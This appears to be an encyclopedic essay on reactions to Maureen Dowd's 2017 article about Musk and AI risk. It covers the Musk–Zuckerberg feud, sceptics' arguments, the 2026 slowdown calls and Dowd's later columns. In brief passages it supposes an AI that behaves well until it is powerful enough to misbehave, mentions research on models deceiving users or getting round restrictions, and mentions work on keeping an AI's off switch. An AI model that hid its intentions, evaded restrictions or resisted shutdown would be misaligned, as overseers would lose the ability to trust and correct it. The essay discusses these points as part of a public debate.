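By 2018 he had taken a position between Musk and Zuckerberg, telling Metz that both men's views were extreme. The threat had not arrived, but he took Facebook's troubles over privacy and misinformation as a warning about what happens when a company does not think ahead. "We need to use the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare," he said, for when things got serious "in the decades to come".

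This is sensible advice, but Hassabis was among the people doing most to shorten the downtime. AlphaGo's success encouraged others to spend more on AI. He could answer that researchers learn how to make AI safe by working on real systems, and DeepMind had a safety group by then. He could also say that somebody less careful would otherwise build advanced AI first, though OpenAI's founders used much the same argument against him.

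His timetable has moved a good deal. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". If he is right, the quiet period he described in 2018 will have lasted about a decade, most of which has already passed.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis then wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google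 DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Amodei wanted the leading laboratories to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, including badges and company laptops. He also wanted governments to regulate the companies and help them coordinate, and democratic countries to try to work with authoritarian ones. He admitted that getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

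Musk and Hassabis now agree on a practical question, nine years after Dowd put them on opposite sides, though Zuckerberg did not join them. The agreement is rather loose. Altman stressed that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, and that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis had a reservation about the details, which include most of what the companies would have to settle, such as who slows down first and how anyone checks.

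### Zuckerberg's dinner and the aviation comparison

Zuckerberg had tried to talk Musk out of his fears before they argued in public. On 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other executives. The Facebook guests tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, and failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told the table, as LeCun, who was there, later recalled to Metz. A few weeks afterwards Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. (This is less hypocritical than it sounds, because a car that steers itself is a long way from superintelligence.)

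In 2016 Zuckerberg called such fears "hysterical" and compared AI with early aviation, saying that people had not rushed to write safety rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. The comparison has some merit. Nobody in 2016 knew what an AGI would look like, so rules written then might well have regulated the wrong thing, and aviation did eventually become extremely safe.

Flying became safe because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. That method works when each accident kills a limited number of people and others survive to learn from it. Bostrom argued that the makers of a superintelligence might get only one attempt. Zuckerberg's comparison depends on the disputed assumption that they would get many.

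### The quarrel of July 2017

In a July 2017 broadcast from his backyard, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He said that he was "really optimistic" about AI and did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He argued that panic at such an early stage could delay things like self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

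Zuckerberg argued that if AI can prevent deaths, people will die if it is slowed down, and those deaths are more certain than a catastrophe that may never happen. Musk replied with an insult and no argument. He later used the same reasoning for Tesla, when he scolded journalists on an earnings call for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent.

The benefits that Zuckerberg named did not require superintelligence. A program can read X-rays without being able to redesign itself or outwit a government. Musk was building self-driving cars as fast as he could while warning about superintelligence, and there is no contradiction in doing both. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger if only an AGI could deliver the largest benefits, such as cures that human researchers have failed to find, but he did not make that case in 2017.

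Zuckerberg conceded part of the case for worrying about AI in April 2018, when he testified before Congress about Facebook's handling of data and misinformation. He said many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and he expected this to be a central question for the next decade and beyond.

### Meta and superintelligence

In 2025 Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division of Meta, formerly Facebook. That July he wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was in sight, that Meta wanted to put it in everyone's hands, and that it would raise new safety concerns. He could no longer argue against Musk that the subject was remote.

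In September 2026, Zuckerberg argued that each company is responsible for making its own AI safe, as ABC News reports in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expected customers to help ensure this, writing that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (quoted in Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026), and he counted legal liability as a second safeguard. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

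Zuckerberg accepted that a company might pause its own work over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that Meta had held back its AI model Muse for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). The delay is some evidence that a company can restrain itself without an agreement, but holding back one model for a few months is easier than staying behind while competitors pull ahead.

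Market pressure does work against faults that customers notice, since nobody will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions. It works less well when an AI serves its customer but harms somebody else, and it would not work at all against a machine that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave. The strawberry picker, for example, would have sold very well in its first few seasons, before it became dangerous. Liability has a similar limit, because a court cannot award damages if nobody survives to claim them.

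*You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that Meta is behind and Zuckerberg wants to catch up. That may well be part of the reason. But the leading companies also have an interest in a slowdown that would preserve their lead, so Amodei's and Altman's motives are open to the same suspicion. Questioning motives also doesn't settle whether customers and courts would be enough.

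## How was the article received?

In her Fortune newsletter, Clancy praised Dowd for "a masterful job of revealing where noted AI enthusiasts stand" on the ethics of AI, but she doubted Musk's sincerity. "Methinks Musk doth protest too much," she wrote, since Tesla's self-driving cars depended on machine learning and so, she said, did SpaceX's rockets. She then repeated Ng's remark to Dowd about how suddenly Musk had joined the debate and how well he saw the value of AI. Ng did not accuse Musk of anything, but right after Clancy's doubts, his remark sounds like an accusation that Musk had a financial motive. Clancy concluded that it hardly mattered whether Musk was really frightened, because "either way, he's raising our collective consciousness".

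The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns on human biotechnology, called the article a "useful extended overview" of what "our Silicon Valley overlords" were discussing. Its reviewer enjoyed Dowd's sarcasm about men who got rich solving "banal problems like how to pay a stranger for stuff online" and now imagined themselves creating a new species. The reviewer also cited Musk's question about how many hours a week a woman needed ("Maybe ten hours?") as a sign that such men thought little about individual people. The reviewer believed that automation raised real economic problems but that politics could fix them, and considered most talk of human-like AI "hot air".

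The same review quotes the biologist and blogger PZ Myers, who was furious about the article. "These intelligences don't exist, and may not exist," he wrote, comparing the debate to two children arguing over whether Darth Vader or Magneto would win a fight.

AI safety researchers barely responded in public. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make advanced AI safe, gave the article one line in its April newsletter. The line named some of the people Dowd quoted, including Yudkowsky and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but offered no opinion (MIRI, 2017). The newsletter's readers were already largely familiar with the arguments.

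### Mars in the headlines

News sites emphasized the article's discussion of colonizing Mars. The Daily Caller News Foundation headlined its story "Elon Musk: We Need To Colonize Mars To Escape Robot Apocalypse" and printed the line about a "bolt-hole" as a quotation from Musk, beginning "One reason we needed to colonize Mars [is]". Newser presented the same line as Dowd's wording.

Newser is almost certainly right. Musk, explaining his own plans, would say that we "need" to colonise Mars. Dowd wrote "needed" because she was paraphrasing him, and someone at the Daily Caller had to add "is" in brackets to make her words a complete sentence. The supposed quotation continues with a sentence about man's power "to act as his own destroyer", which comes from John Galt's speech in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Musk may have recited Rand to Dowd, but Dowd more likely quoted the novel herself.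 The Daily Caller News Foundation gives its stories free to other publishers, who could repeat its mistakes.

The Daily Caller's story also left out the best objection to Musk's plan to escape AI by going to Mars. In Dowd's article, Hassabis answered that AI would simply follow people there. The Daily Caller instead reported that, according to Musk, the robots "may not follow humanity to Mars to finish us off".

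Later in 2017, LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported Musk's fear that competition over AI would start a third world war, and described him as half-joking about Mars to a colleague. Hassabis was never Musk's colleague, but a half-joke is probably closer to the tone of their conversation than a solemn announcement to Vanity Fair.

### Did Musk mean it?

Others had doubted Musk's sincerity before Clancy did. Newser reported that Dowd's article itself included critics who called him a "drama queen" who talked about AI to build his brand. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) mentions a reading of his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as a "pre-emptive strike" against public hostility that might have made AI less profitable. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says that talk of existential risk can help technology companies in general by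 making their products sound powerful and by leading to rules that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot.

Musk answered the point about Tesla by distinguishing a car's software from an AGI. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reports that in March 2018 he complained on Twitter that Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, did not understand the difference. Musk wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function", meaning a goal without a limit. He made up the figure of a million, since nobody had built an AGI to measure, but the distinction is sound and refutes Clancy's argument.

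*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which catalogues arguments against worrying about AI and answers each one, is the clearest case of scholars using Dowd's article, and there seem to be few others. It cites her on the accusation that Musk's warnings were good for sales. One of its answers is that he had given the $10 million two years before a critic accused him of manipulating the news, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks the gift was part of the manipulation. A better answer, in a footnote, is that Musk had subjects that were easier to sell, such as colonising Mars. The headlines of March 2017 tend to support this.

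The best evidence that Musk meant his warnings is how he behaved in private. He argued with Page late at night until it ended their friendship, and he told Zuckerberg's dinner guests the same thing he told the public. Vance, who had spent a lot of time with him, told Dowd that when Musk "plays this scenario out in his head, it doesn't end well for people". This doesn't make Musk disinterested. In 2026, Zvi was still discussing "safety, or the lack thereof" at xAI in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk may well have been frightened in 2017 and cared more about winning later. Either way, his motives are not evidence for or against the danger of superintelligence.

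### Was superintelligence a fantasy?

Myers mostly asserted that it was, while Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued for it in 2017. On his blog, The Technium, he listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and countered each with a "heresy". The two most important are that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that human minds are not general-purpose and AI will not be either. He also thought cost would limit attempts to copy human thinking in other materials, and that intelligence was only one of the things progress requires.

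The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had made a similar case in a talk. He called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0" and compared it to string theory, because it was fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment". *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (Boing Boing, June 2026) recommended the talk, including its joke that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have talked a cat into a carrier.

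Musk's argument does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, which Kelly is right to say does not exist. A machine would be dangerous if it were better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, even if it were bad at physical tasks such as catching a cat. It could get people to do those tasks for it, as Hawking could have done. *AI Risk Skepticism* uses a passage from Dowd's article to argue that an AI with full control of the internet "could have far more effect on the world" than one that controlled a sophisticated robot.

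Progress since 2017 has weakened some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. Kelly's claim that AI would not be general-purpose looks weak now that the same models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. Cegłowski's comparison with string theory has also aged badly, because researchers now routinely run experiments on whether models deceive their users or get round restrictions. Myers was right that the machines did not exist, and superintelligence still does not. He may also have been right that it would "definitely not exist in the form these smart guys are imagining", since the most capable systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which none of the press reports on Dowd's article mentions. Kelly's doubt about whether intelligence can keep expanding still stands, because a model that proves hard theorems is evidence that AI can surpass experts in a field, but much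 weaker evidence that it can redesign itself until nobody can stop it.

### Replies to Musk's later warnings

Two other criticisms from 2017 often appear alongside the reviews of Dowd's article, but they were not responses to it. In July Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was an existential risk and that regulation should begin early. Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, replied to that speech in *Apocalyptomania*, pointing out how badly people forecast technology. A 1937 report for President Roosevelt missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the science behind most of them already existed.

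He then made a forecast of his own. "No one is trying to build an all-encompassing, universal, AI," he wrote, because customers wanted specialised systems and a general one would have no advantage in cost or efficiency. This was wrong when he wrote it, since DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build one. His reasoning about customers and cost has turned out wrong too. Companies now sell general models to programmers, lawyers and schoolchildren, because training one large system and using it for everything is often cheaper than building many small ones.

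Howard's stronger objection was that if people treat extinction as infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit, and nobody should ever invent anything. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport traces the fear of rogue AI to the same habit of multiplying a very small probability by an enormous loss, and sees it in Musk's case for Mars. The objection works against people who think the danger is remote, but not against Musk, who thought it was likely. Nor does it work against the machine-learning researchers in a well-known survey, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, which is too large a risk to count as tiny.

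The other critic was Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. In August The Irish Times (2017) contrasted his essay on AI policy with a tweet in which Musk had called AI a greater risk than North Korea. Calo wrote that nothing in the literature suggested that AI could fully model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal", and that warnings of an apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had no formal training in the field. That was true of Musk and Hawking, but Bostrom had a master's degree in computational neuroscience, a neighbouring field. Others who were worried about AI had better credentials. Russell had written the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, and Legg, who thought human extinction would probably occur, had a doctorate in machine intelligence.

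### Did the billionaires crowd out everyone else?

Howard also complained that talk of an apocalypse distracted people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. That complaint applies at least as well to a magazine feature about Musk as to his speech.

The claim that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI destroying humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, Dowd's newspaper. The headlines about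 existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group.

In one contrary result, people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

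Five headlines are limited exposure, however, and the more plausible worry is about institutions. Readers can fear two things at once, but legislative committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more dismissive of the charge. It argues that technology executives probably dominate policy debates because of the power and money they already had. That seems right about Musk, whom Vanity Fair would have profiled even if he had never mentioned AI.

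The complaint about expertise is harder to answer. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, followed the warnings of prestigious commentators between 2014 and 2018 and judged their knowledge of AI "questionable", whatever they knew about other fields. Dowd quoted researchers, including Hassabis, Ng and Russell, but Hassabis and Ng were also executives, and Newser's summary names no researchers. When Metz wrote about the same feud in 2018, he gave far more space to LeCun and Etzioni, who could explain why many of their colleagues were unmoved. Dowd seems not to have included anyone who studied biased algorithms or police software. Lanier came closest, with his old complaint that companies used people's work without paying for it.

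### What Dowd thought later

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. Dowd responded with a column titled "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse", which Picciano called "spot-on" in *Maureen Dowd on "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse"*. She compared OpenAI to the aliens in an episode of *The Twilight Zone* whose book *To Serve Man* turns out to be a cookbook. Altman and Musk were allies when Dowd listened to them in 2016, but now she preferred Musk. Whatever one thought of his "recent unraveling", she wrote, he had been "passionate in working against rogue AI", while Altman no longer presented himself as "humanity's watchdog". She did not want someone with a sunny disposition in charge.

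Musk lost that credit within two years. In Dowd's autumn 2025 column, which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted as *We're all going to die soonish* (2025), she again grouped him with Altman, this time among entrepreneurs who had once worried about AI without a kill switch and were now "racing ahead". She repeated Yudkowsky's explanation that each wanted to be "the God Emperor of the Earth". Dowd recalled that when she met Yudkowsky in 2017, he was studying how to make an AI want to keep its off switch while it modified itself. By 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, wanted international treaties that nations would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

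In a later column, Dowd wrote in her own voice that "an Armageddon is coming." The Vanity Fair article included the views of Kurzweil, Lanier and Ng, but the column quotes nobody who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. By then she was more certain of catastrophe than most of the people she had interviewed for the magazine.

Dowd reprinted her profile of Musk in *Notorious*, a collection of her celebrity portraits, alongside pieces on Paul Newman, Al Pacino and Tom Ford. Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral and a warm admirer of hers, called it the best essay explaining AI he had seen and said it "should scare the bejaysus out of everyone who contemplates the future". He warned readers that she wrote it before Musk's turn to the radical right.
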